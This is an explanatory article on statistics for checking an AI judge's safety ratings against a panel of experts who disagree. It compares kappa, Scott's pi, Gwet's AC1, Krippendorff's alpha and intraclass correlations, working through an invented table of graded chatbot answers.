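# Agreement coefficients for comparing a model's ratings with a panel of experts who disagree

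## What is being compared when a model is scored against an expert panel

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same things independently reach the same judgements. Researchers in psychology, medicine and content analysis have long measured it with two types of statistics. Kappa-type coefficients compare the raters' agreement with the agreement expected by chance, and intraclass correlations estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the things scored. People who evaluate AI systems now use both. They ask several experts to grade a set of chatbot answers for safety, have a language model grade the same answers, and report how closely the model's grades match the experts'. If the match seems close enough, the model grades the remaining answers, since it works faster and costs far less. A model used this way is usually called a judge.

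Agreement coefficients come from settings where raters are interchangeable. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond correlation* that a model is not interchangeable with human raters, because people supply the standard it is checked against and its mistakes tend to be systematic, whereas the coefficients allow for random ones. When the experts disagree among themselves, "agreement with the panel" can also mean several things.

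### The rating table

All these comparisons start from a table with one row for each item to be graded and one column for each rater's grades, including the model's. In the invented example below, a panel of five clinicians (A to E) independently graded six chatbot answers as 1 (safe), 2 (borderline) or 3 (unsafe).

| Item: what the chatbot did | A | B | C | D | E | Experts giving 1 / 2 / 3 | Model |
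|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gave sleep tips to a user with insomnia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 / 1 / 0 | 1 |
| 2. Declined to state an overdose amount and gave a crisis line | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 / 1 / 1 | 1 |
| 3. Replied warmly to a user who self-harms but named no service | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 / 1 / 2 | 2 |
| 4. Told a user who claimed to be a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 / 4 / 1 | 2 |
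| 5. Suggested halving an antidepressant without asking the prescriber | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 / 3 / 2 | 2 |
| 6. Stated a lethal dose | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 3 |
| Mean grade | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.50 | | 1.83 |

A rater's column gives their marginal distribution, which is how often they use each grade across all the items. A uses grade 1 three times, grade 2 twice and grade 3 once. E never uses grade 1, and grades every item one step above A except the last, where A already gives the top grade. A tendency like this to grade higher or lower than the other raters, whatever the item, is called a rater effect.

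Each row gives an item's panel distribution, which is the proportion of the panel that assigned the item each grade. For item 3, the distribution is 40% safe, 20% borderline and 40% unsafe.

Most evaluations replace the panel's distribution of grades with a single consensus label per item, usually the modal (most common) grade. This loses little information on item 4. Item 3 has no single modal grade, and the obvious alternatives, the mean and the median, both give 2, which only E chose. The rule for forming the label matters even without ties. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which had two experts and a model look for errors, counted an error as present only when both experts had flagged it. If one flag had been enough, the same expert annotations would have yielded at least as many errors and probably more, and a model that seemed to flag too many errors under the strict rule might have seemed to flag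 too few under the loose one.

### Four questions behind one figure

Evaluators rarely say what they want an agreement figure to show. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, lists nine statistics that studies commonly report as evidence of alignment with human raters. These statistics address at least four questions, and each question has a different answer in the invented table.

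The experts can be compared with each other, without using the model's ratings. Five experts form ten pairs, so six items give sixty comparisons. The paired experts gave the same rating in 31 of them, or 52%.

A model can be scored on how often it matches the panel's central grade, measured here by the median. The model gives the panel's median on all six items, and no expert does so on more than five.

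One way to test whether the model could pass for a panel member is to compare its grades with each expert's in turn. The model gives the same grade as the expert in 20 of 30 comparisons, or 67%, so it agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other. Whether it passes is debatable, because that level of agreement is unusually high for a panel member.

The model does not reproduce the panel's spread on each item. It gives a 2 to item 3, on which the panel is evenly split, and also to item 4, which four out of five experts call borderline. Anyone who saw only the model's ratings would think the two items were the same kind of case.

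Different comparisons give different answers in real data too. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three models and three people scored the same 300 items. The correlation (1 means that scores rise and fall exactly together) averaged 0.71 between two people, 0.83 between two models, and about 0.65 between one model and one person. Yet the mean of the three models' scores correlated with the mean of the three people's scores at 0.77 to 0.80, depending on the group of languages, because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each rater. The models also scored 0.21 points lower than the people on average, a difference that correlation does not measure. *M-GATE* concludes that the models' combined score is a reliable stand-in for human consensus, and the correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 are decent support for that. They don't support replacing one person with one model, because a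 single model's scores correlate less with a person's than another person's scores do.

A more misleading habit is to compare two agreement figures that measure different things. Elangovan and colleagues looked at a dataset in which five people had each judged whether one sentence follows from another. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, individual people agreed with each other at 0.70, and a model's majority answer agreed with the human majority at 0.72. These overall figures are nearly equal, but the corresponding figures differ widely when the items are sorted by how much the people agreed. On items where all five people gave the same answer, the model scored only 0.83, compared with 1 for the people. On the items that divided people most, it scored 0.37, compared with their 0.04. Part of this contrast comes from the sorting itself, since the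 human figure on unanimous items has to be 1. But the model still missed the shared answer on 11% of the unanimous items, which the overall figures don't show.

Agreement with the panel's average and agreement with its individual members also need separate tests. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applied both to 54 models, using 1,994 answers that three experts had each scored for accuracy. The scores of 36 models correlated at 0.80 or higher with the experts' average score, but only 27 of those 36 agreed with the individual experts about as well as, or better than, the experts agreed with each other. A model that always scores a little too harshly can pass the correlation test and fail the comparison with individuals, which is presumably what happened to some of the other nine. Four models agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other, like the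 one in the invented table. Han and colleagues call these models super-consistent and acknowledge that this could mean either that they are more reliable or that they oversimplify hard cases.

Safety evaluations often make only the panel-member comparison. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for harmful patterns of behaviour, had two people label each of 90 model responses as a violation or not. The judge agreed with individual people in 86.7% of comparisons, and the people agreed with each other in 88.9%. This suggests that the judge is roughly as consistent with people as they are with one another, but two labels per item are too few to tell much about the spread.

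High agreement among the experts does not settle whether a model could join them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes three human grades per item, replaces one at random with the model's, and tests whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. Every model passed on one dataset where people agreed at 0.72, and none passed on another where they agreed at 0.90. Overall, 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed, and in 49 of those 71 the model's grades raised agreement. Higher agreement helps someone who needs one dependable grade per item, which is the use Omar and colleagues mainly have in mind, but it is a defect for someone studying the disagreement. They also offer a stricter version of the test that fails a model for raising agreement too much.

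They also simulated a panel split into a larger and a smaller camp. A model whose ratings matched the larger camp usually passed, but one whose ratings matched the smaller camp rarely did when the larger camp dominated. So a model that "could pass for a panel member" is one that rates like a typical member.

### Why experts disagree

How much the spread matters depends on what produced it. The invented table has three sources built in.

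Suppose that C misread item 2 and would grade it 1 on a second look. Such a slip carries no information about the answer. Using more raters or taking more care would reduce its effect, and nobody should want a model to imitate it.

E's extra step on nearly every item is a difference in strictness, which educational testing calls severity. Such differences can be large. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teamwork with AI, four raters scored the same submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. These gaps cancelled out when the study compared teams, because all four raters had scored everything, but they matter when a grade triggers an action. If a developer blocks every answer graded 3, E's grades block half the answers in the table and A's block one. E may use the scale differently or may tolerate less risk. In the second case, the experts disagree about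 how much risk is acceptable, and a model that follows the panel's average favors one position in that disagreement.

Item 3 shows a difference in standards. Suppose B and D hold that any reply to a person who self-harms must point to a service, while A and C care most about keeping that person talking. Moving someone's whole scale up or down won't reconcile them, because they value different things in the answer. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) calls differences in overall severity "level noise" and differences in what each judge values "pattern noise", terms it borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. They reserve "noise" for variation in judgements that ought to be identical, so applying the word to item 3 assumes that two clinicians ought to give it the same grade, which is the point in dispute. *Maximizing Signal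 in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for lapses and unclear instructions, and classes disagreement that stems from beliefs and experience as signal.

A single round of grading cannot separate these sources. C's 3 on item 2 and B's 3 on item 3 look the same, so evaluators need repeat grades or reasons to tell them apart. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give two examples of repeat grading. Someone who marks a true claim about the planets as true one day and false the next has slipped, whereas someone who twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false probably lacks the medical knowledge. The second example shows that a stable grade can still be wrong, so persistence is only a first hint that a disagreement is worth keeping.

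Asking experts for their reasons can help separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had annotators explain each label and later judge whether each label-explanation pair was valid. They treat labels with valid reasons as legitimate variation and the rest as errors. Interviews can serve the same purpose. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, used them to trace disagreements among three psychiatrists to differences in strictness and standards.

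How common slips are will vary with the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. The remaining disagreements may not all be principled. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that the form may force raters to choose a single grade, a complication that the three sources leave out. If A and D both find 2 and 3 defensible for item 5 but tick different boxes, the table records a disagreement that hardly exists. They propose letting raters mark every grade they consider reasonable. In their test of five commercial models on toxic comments, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the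 one they found by allowing for forced choices.

### One grade, several grades or probabilities

The model's column in the table holds one grade per item, as in most evaluations that use a model as a judge. One grade is enough to compare the model with the panel's centre or with individual members, but it cannot match the spread of the panel's grades on an item, because a single grade has no spread.

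An evaluator can instead run the model many times on the same item, with some randomness switched on, and count the grades. The evaluator can then compare the most frequent grade with the panel's centre, treat a single run as a panel member, and compare the distribution of grades with the panel's. However, repeated runs show how much one rater varies from itself, which is closer to an expert's slips than to a difference between experts. Elangovan and colleagues drew 20 answers per item from the model in the sentence task. On the items that most divided the people, agreement was 0.04 among the people and 0.93 among the model's runs, so the model's distribution was far too narrow to match theirs.

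Repeated runs also do not remove a rater effect. In the preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026), an independent researcher, had 12 models score Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, at least three times each. The models' average severity differed by up to 219 points, although their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Averaging the runs made each model's scores steadier but did not make them as accurate as a second trained human's.

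The remaining option is to obtain a probability for each grade, for example by asking the model to state one. For item 3, a good set of probabilities would be 40%, 20% and 40%, which a single grade can't convey. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared stated probabilities with repeated runs in 120 settings. Stated probabilities came closer to the human spread, while repeated runs predicted the majority label better, so the better form of output depends on which of the two the evaluator wants to know. Neither form is a safe substitute for a panel so far, since *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes the match between models' distributions and human disagreement as partial and variable across models. Probabilities also make it harder to treat the model as one more panel member. An expert gives one grade per item, so the evaluator has to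 draw or choose a grade from the model's probabilities to fill a column, and always choosing the most probable grade loses the spread.

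## Kappa-type coefficients and the rating frequencies they assume

The five clinicians in the invented table gave the same grade in 52% of their paired comparisons, and the model matched individual clinicians in 67%. Neither percentage is corrected for chance agreement, which is how often the raters would have agreed if they had graded the answers without reading them. Kappa-type coefficients subtract an estimate of chance agreement, and they differ mainly in how they estimate it. When one grade is far more common than the others, as "safe" often is for chatbot answers, the same set of grades can produce a coefficient of 0.44 or 0.88, depending on the estimate used.

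### Why raw agreement cannot be converted

Raters who assign grades at random will still agree sometimes, and how often depends on the number of grades and how often each rater uses them. Carletta (1996) calculates this chance agreement in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, an influential argument for using kappa in computational linguistics. With two grades used equally often, two raters agree by chance on half the items, and with four grades on a quarter. If both raters put 95% of the items in the same category, they agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them, so a reported agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Scoring each rater against the panel's majority doesn't correct for this. Carletta points out that with two categories, that method guarantees at least 50% agreement, because the raters themselves make up the majority.

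Kappa-type coefficients share one formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most agreement that raters could reach beyond chance, and the coefficient is the share of that agreement they reached. The coefficient is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

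This formula needs the chance agreement as well as the observed percentage. In October 2025 OpenAI reported agreement of 71–77% among clinicians who had judged its model's answers. If chance agreement was 0.5, kappa lies between (0.71 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.42 and (0.77 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54. If chance agreement was 0.7, the same percentages give 0.03 to 0.23. A chance agreement of 0.7 isn't extreme, since two raters reach it when each gives the same one of two grades to about 82% of the answers. The published range could therefore reflect moderate agreement or agreement barely better than chance, and a reader can't tell which without knowing how often the clinicians used each grade. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* makes the same point about people who judged whether something was "appropriate", saying that nobody can tell whether their ratings had any validity unless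 the report gives the percentage they called appropriate.

### Whose frequencies set chance agreement

In the table below, aₖ and bₖ are the shares of items to which raters A and B give grade k, mₖ is the share of all raters' pooled ratings that are k, and q is the number of grades on the scale. The sums are over all grades.

| Coefficient | Raters | Whose marginal distribution | Chance agreement |
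|---|---|---|---|
| S (1954) | two | nobody's: every grade is equally likely | 1/q |
| Scott's pi (1955) | two | both raters' grades pooled | Σ mₖ² |
| Cohen's kappa (1960) | two | each rater's own | Σ aₖbₖ |
| Weighted kappa (1968) | two | each rater's own | as for kappa, with a weight for each size of disagreement |
| Fleiss' kappa (1971) | three or more | all raters' grades pooled | Σ mₖ² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | all raters' grades pooled | expected disagreement instead, from all pairs of grades |
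| Gwet's AC1 (2008) | two or more | all raters' grades pooled | Σ mₖ(1 − mₖ) / (q − 1) |

Clinicians A and E agree only on the last of the six answers in the invented table. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each clinician's own grade frequencies. A used the three grades 3, 2 and 1 times and E used them 0, 3 and 3 times, so chance agreement is (3×0 + 2×3 + 1×3) / 36 = 0.25 and kappa is −0.11. Scott's pi pools the twelve grades into frequencies of 3, 5 and 4, which raises chance agreement to (9 + 25 + 16) / 144 = 0.35 and gives a pi of −0.28. Pi is lower because it counts E's strictness as disagreement, while kappa treats part of that strictness as expected from two raters who use the grades so differently.

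Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, reject as a misconception the conclusion some methodologists have drawn from this, that pi and alpha need raters with similar marginal distributions. They argue that pooled coefficients estimate how often any two raters would agree by chance, while Cohen's kappa estimates it for the particular two who did the grading. The choice of coefficient should therefore depend on what the developer wants to know. Cohen's kappa suits a developer who only wants to know how one fixed model relates to one fixed expert. If the model is to stand in for an expert, flagging three times as many answers as the expert does has consequences, and it's hard to see why the coefficient should make any allowance for the difference.

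Kappa and pi often differ very little. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, with raw agreement of 0.70, kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341. Even a small difference can matter when a study has to meet a fixed threshold. Suppose two raters sort 150 items into two categories. They agree on 70 items in one category and 55 in the other, and in all 25 disagreements the same rater chooses the first category. Kappa is then 0.672 and pi is 0.663, so only kappa meets the 0.67 minimum common in content analysis.

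Neither coefficient distinguishes small disagreements from large ones. A and E differ by one step on five answers, and an unweighted coefficient treats each of those differences like one between "safe" and "unsafe". Cohen's weighted kappa gives each pair of grades a weight for how serious the difference is, and equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected weighted disagreement. If the weight is the number of steps between the grades, A and E's kappa rises from −0.11 to 0.17. If the weight is the square of that number, kappa is 0.44, and with these squared weights it comes close to an intraclass correlation. A weighted kappa therefore means little unless the study states its weights, since the same grades can give very different values.

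Fleiss' kappa measures observed agreement as the proportion of pairs of raters who agree on an item, which is 0.52 for the five clinicians. They used the three grades 9, 10 and 11 times respectively, so chance agreement is (81 + 100 + 121) / 900 = 0.34, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.27. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's coefficient rather than Cohen's kappa, because it pools the raters' grades. Warrens (2012), in *On the Equivalence of Multirater Kappas Based on 2-Agreement and 3-Agreement*, gives the version that extends Cohen's kappa, which adds up chance agreement pair by pair from each rater's own frequencies. For the five clinicians it is 0.29. Warrens also proves that, with two grades, the stricter method of counting only triples in which all three raters agree gives the same coefficient as counting pairs. Counting groups of four does change the coefficient, lowering it in one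 of his two invented examples and raising it in the other.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with expected disagreement calculated by pairing every grade in the table with every other, regardless of rater or item. If all disagreements count equally, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample correction, which raises the clinicians' figure from 0.27 to 0.30. Alpha can also be calculated when grades are missing, and with any measure of distance between grades. The clinicians' alpha is 0.34 if the distance is the number of steps between grades, and 0.39 if it is the square of that number. Artstein and Poesio recommend weighted, alpha-like coefficients for many tasks but concede that the choice of distance makes the value harder to interpret.

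In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) bases AC1 on the assumption that raters guess only on the items they are unsure about. Two raters then agree by chance when at least one of them guesses and their grades match. With two grades, Gwet sets the probability of a match after a guess at 1/2. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by how evenly they spread their grades. If they flag a share m of the items, the approximation is 4m(1 − m), which is 1 when they flag half the items and close to 0 when they flag almost none or almost all. Multiplying by 1/2 gives a chance agreement of 2m(1 − m), which never exceeds 0.5, whereas chance agreement under Scott's formula approaches 1 as the grades become more lopsided. For the five clinicians, who used all three grades about equally, AC1 is 0.28, almost the same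 as Fleiss' kappa.

### The same grades under different coefficients

Suppose an expert and a model each sort 100 chatbot answers into "safe" and "unsafe". Each flags 10 answers as unsafe, and 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flags, so raw agreement is 0.90. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the coefficient is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. The table compares this case with five others, all calculated from the formulas above.

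| Answers flagged by expert / model / both | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | AC1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 / 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 50 / 50 / 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 / 30 / 10 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 20 / 20 / 10 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 10 / 10 / 1 (model flags at random) | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
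| 10 / 0 / 0 (model never flags) | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The top two rows have the same raw agreement, but kappa is 0.44 in one and 0.80 in the other. This is the prevalence effect, in which kappa falls as one grade becomes rarer, even if raw agreement stays the same.

In the third row, the model flags every answer that the expert flagged and 20 more. Because the model flags 30 answers and the expert flags 10, they must disagree on at least 20, so raw agreement can't exceed 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66, so kappa can't exceed 0.14 / 0.34 = 0.41. Even a model that ranks the answers by danger exactly as the expert does can't score higher if it flags 30 answers to the expert's 10. A low kappa can therefore mean that the model can't recognise unsafe answers, or only that it is stricter than the expert. Comparing how many answers each flagged is the quickest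 way to find out whether strictness plays a part. Strictness is much easier to correct than poor recognition, for instance by moving the model's threshold.

In both the third and fourth rows, the expert and model agree on 80 answers and give 40 flags between them, yet Cohen's kappa is higher in the row where their flagging rates differ. Pi is the same in both rows. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows the general result that, at fixed agreement, raters with similar marginal distributions get the lower kappa. Artstein and Poesio find this less paradoxical than it sounds, since Cohen's formula merely discounts some of the disagreement that comes from different frequencies. Their description of the formula is fair, but an evaluator who ranks models by kappa can still end up preferring the one whose flagging rate is further from the expert's.

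### The dispute over the prevalence effect

Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out in 1990 that kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. Gwet gives an extreme example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, only the first finds it in 5, and only the second finds it in 2, so they never agree that it is absent. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

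However, the coefficient near zero in this example is correct if the purpose was to find people without the trait. The two raters recorded the trait as absent seven times in total, but never for the same person, so they showed no sign of being able to agree on who lacked it. The same reasoning often applies to safety evaluation, because the rare grade is the one people act on.

Gwet also makes a more general argument. He assumes that each rater is equally accurate on items with and without the trait, and that the raters' correct classifications are independent. Raw agreement then depends only on the raters' accuracy, not on how common the trait is. But kappa is furthest from zero when half the items have the trait, and is zero when all or none do. Gwet sees this as a flaw in the estimate of chance agreement, since the raters' accuracy has not changed.

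Suppose two raters each classify 85% of safe answers and 85% of unsafe answers correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of answers, whatever share is unsafe. Kappa is 0.49 if half the answers are unsafe and 0.26 if one in ten is. The raters' skill is the same in both cases, as Gwet says, but their flags are less trustworthy in the second. When one rater flags an answer as unsafe, the other flags it too 75% of the time in the evenly split set, but only 42% of the time when one answer in ten is unsafe, because false alarms on the many safe answers then outnumber correct flags. Kappa falls as the flags become less trustworthy, while AC1 rises from 0.49 to 0.61.

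So whether the prevalence effect is a defect depends on what the coefficient is for. It is a reasonable complaint about kappa if you want a property of the raters that carries over from one set of items to another, but not if you need to know how far to trust a flag in a particular set. The effect also means that an evaluator can't assume a kappa from a balanced test set will hold in a service where unsafe answers are rare. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, selected 100 chats from a German crisis line, 25 at each of four levels of suicide risk, and acknowledge that the natural mix is different. That's a sensible way to get enough high-risk cases, but the agreement measured in such a sample can't be assumed to hold for the natural mix.

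To remove the prevalence effect, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) proposed a "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", which for two grades is twice the raw agreement minus one. Gwet (2008) notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that it equals an older index, S, which sets chance agreement at one over the number of grades. The adjustment works by ignoring the rating frequencies, which leaves raw agreement on another scale. S also depends on grades that nobody uses. In the example with 10 flags each, adding an "unsure" option that no one ticked would raise S from 0.80 to 0.85 and AC1 from 0.88 to 0.89, but leave Cohen's kappa at 0.44.

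In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, had nine raters, mostly psychiatrists, interview 67 patients for personality disorders. They found AC1 more stable than kappa and less affected by prevalence, and recommend considering it. But stability only counts in AC1's favour if AC1 is also low when agreement is poor, and the last two rows of the table suggest that it isn't. A model that flags ten answers at random gets an AC1 of 0.78, and one that never flags anything gets 0.89, slightly more than the model that found half of the expert's unsafe answers.

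Vach and Gerke (2023) explain where these values come from in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. Kappa compares observed agreement with an expected rate of agreement, whereas AC1 compares it with an expected rate of disagreement. For two grades, this expected disagreement is 2m(1 − m), the rate at which two raters would disagree if both flagged a share m at random. At fixed agreement, therefore, kappa falls and AC1 rises as the flagged share moves away from one half. They also show that when two raters' grades have no association, kappa is always zero but AC1 can be positive or negative.

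Gwet's argument for AC1 starts from the reasonable objection that kappa's zero point assumes raters who guess on every item, which no trained clinician does. The weaker step is inferring guessing from evenly spread grades. Gwet justifies that inference for traits that are very rare or very common, where an even spread would be suspicious. But when half the answers in a set really are unsafe, two careful experts will spread their grades evenly, and the formula will treat all their grades as guesses. If a model never flags anything, its grades have no spread, so the formula sets its rate of guessing to zero.

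The coefficients also differ on clinical instruments. The Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk is a list of 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness, a previous attempt or widowhood, which a rater marks as present or absent. Thomas and colleagues report that the study validating the German version found a median agreement per factor of 0.64 by Cohen's kappa and 0.85 by AC1. If both medians came from one factor, and the two raters marked it equally often, we can work out how often they agreed and how often they marked it as present. Let d be the share of disagreements and c be kappa's chance agreement. Pi equals kappa when the raters' frequencies match, and with two grades AC1's chance agreement is one minus pi's, so here it is 1 − c. Then d / (1 − c) = 0.36 and d / c = 0.15, which gives c = 0.71 and d = 0.11. The raters would have agreed on 89% of patients and marked the factor as present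 in about 18%.

This is only an illustration, since the medians may well belong to different factors, but it is not an unusual one. The split is almost the same as the one that lowers the kappa for OpenAI's percentages to between 0.03 and 0.23. Here agreement is 89% instead of 71–77%, so kappa is still a respectable 0.64.

For a safety evaluation in which "unsafe" is the rare grade, kappa or pi is the safer choice, because a model cannot score well on either by never flagging. Reporting AC1 as well shows how much the result depends on how chance agreement is modelled. The four counts (flagged by both, by the expert only, by the model only, by neither) are still needed alongside these coefficients. They are enough to calculate every two-grade coefficient in this section, as well as agreement on each grade separately. In the example with 10 flags each, the expert and the model gave 20 flags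 between them, and 10 of these (the 5 shared flags, counted once for each rater) matched the other rater's grade, so agreement on "unsafe" is 50%. Agreement on "safe" is 94%. For the model that never flags, the figures are 0% and 95%.

### Verbal labels

Most readers see kappa values described with adjectives, usually the set that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They did not derive the boundaries from the consequences of errors, the accuracy that a given value implies, or anything else. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

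The same raters can receive several of these labels without any change in skill. In the earlier example, two people are each right on 85% of items. If the items are spread evenly over the grades and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, their kappa is 0.49 (moderate) with two grades and 0.69 (substantial) with ten. If there are two grades and one of them applies to one item in ten, their kappa falls to fair.

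The choice of panel members can have the same effect. Gwet reports on nine psychologists who assigned 40 images of adolescents to five stages of physical development. For all nine, kappa was 0.62 and AC1 was 0.63, because no single stage dominated enough to separate the two. Leaving out one psychologist gave a kappa between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on who was left out, and that range crosses the line between moderate and substantial agreement. Leaving out two widened the range to roughly 0.59 to 0.72.

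Kappa is also subject to sampling error. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, corrected the earlier formulas for kappa's standard error, most of which had overstated it. For the expert and model who flagged 10 answers each and had a kappa of 0.44, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.16 to 0.73. That interval spans four of Landis and Koch's five labels. Even so, it is optimistic, because the formula is meant for large samples and only 15 of the 100 answers received the rare grade from either rater.

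The labels for kappa are plainly wrong when applied to AC1. Vach and Gerke advise against using them this way, as does a guide for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025), because the two coefficients' values aren't comparable. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire* (2023), which examined what patients report to Norway's register of tonsil operations, still used the same five labels for both coefficients and relied on AC1 and raw agreement where the coefficients diverged. Under that rule, the model that never flags an unsafe answer would be in almost perfect agreement with the expert. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* (2025), a study of growth marks in milk teeth, handled the problem better. It reported both coefficients because nobody has yet established thresholds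 for AC1.

Other fields use different thresholds. According to Carletta's summary, Krippendorff says that content analysts generally regard values above 0.8 as good and allow tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, though he cautions that this depends on what the grades are for. Thomas and colleagues, who measured agreement with alpha, reserve "substantial" for 0.80 and above and call values from 0.60 to 0.66 weak, including the 0.65 that another paper would call substantial.

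*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports that Landis and Koch's scale is the one cited most often in AI evaluation, and calls its use as a pass mark for model judges a category error. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no chance-corrected coefficient. He picked the papers to cover known types of failure, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but the omission is not rare. Caban proposes his own thresholds for alpha: at least 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and at least 0.80 where a score decides whether a system is deployed. Basing the threshold on the consequences of wrong grades is better than using the same verbal label for every use, but the numbers are still conventions, and the prevalence effect applies to them too. A panel that reaches 0.80 on a balanced set of answers may fall well short of it on the answers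 that users actually receive.

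## Intraclass correlations and the rater population they assume

An intraclass correlation (ICC) treats grades as numbers rather than categories and estimates the share of their variance that comes from differences between the items. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, described six versions, which range from 0.17 to 0.91 on one small dataset. They complained that many researchers didn't know the difference or didn't report which version they had used. The versions differ partly in what they assume about where the raters come from, and such assumptions are awkward when one of the raters is a language model.

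### Splitting a grade into parts

Behind the ICC is a simple account of how a grade arises:

grade = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is how far the item's true level is above or below the average item's. The rater effect is the rater's general strictness or leniency. The residual is everything else, including slips and a rater's particular view of a particular item. Shrout and Fleiss write slips and particular views as separate terms, but point out that nobody can estimate them separately unless raters grade the same items more than once.

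The ICC needs an estimate of how much each part varies. For *n* items and *k* raters, these come from four quantities called mean squares:

- MSI is *k* times the variance of the items' mean grades.
- MSR is *n* times the variance of the raters' mean grades.
- MSE measures what remains after subtracting each item's and each rater's effect: the sum of the squared remainders, divided by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1).
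- MSW is the variance of the grades within an item, averaged over the items. It mixes rater effects with residuals.

An item's mean grade still contains residual error, so MSI estimates the residual variance plus *k* times the item variance. MSE estimates the residual variance alone. The item variance is therefore (MSI − MSE) / *k*, and by the same reasoning the rater variance is (MSR − MSE) / *n*.

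For the five clinicians in the invented table, MSI is 1.97, MSR is 0.55 and MSE is 0.39. This gives a variance of 0.32 between chatbot answers (the items), which is 43% of the total, a rater variance of 0.03 (4%) and a residual variance of 0.39 (53%). The rater variance, which measures differences in strictness, is small even though E is clearly stricter than A. Most of the disagreement is about particular answers, such as the reply to the user who self-harms, so training the clinicians to be equally strict would barely raise their ICC.

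### Six forms and their formulas

| Form | Who grades the items | ICC of one rater's grade | ICC of the mean of *k* raters' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way random | a different set of raters for each item | (MSI − MSW) / (MSI + (*k* − 1)MSW) | (MSI − MSW) / MSI |
| Two-way random | the same raters for every item, drawn from a larger population | (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (*k* − 1)MSE + *k*(MSR − MSE)/*n*) | (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (MSR − MSE)/*n*) |
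| Two-way mixed | the same raters for every item, and no others are of interest | (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (*k* − 1)MSE) | (MSI − MSE) / MSI |

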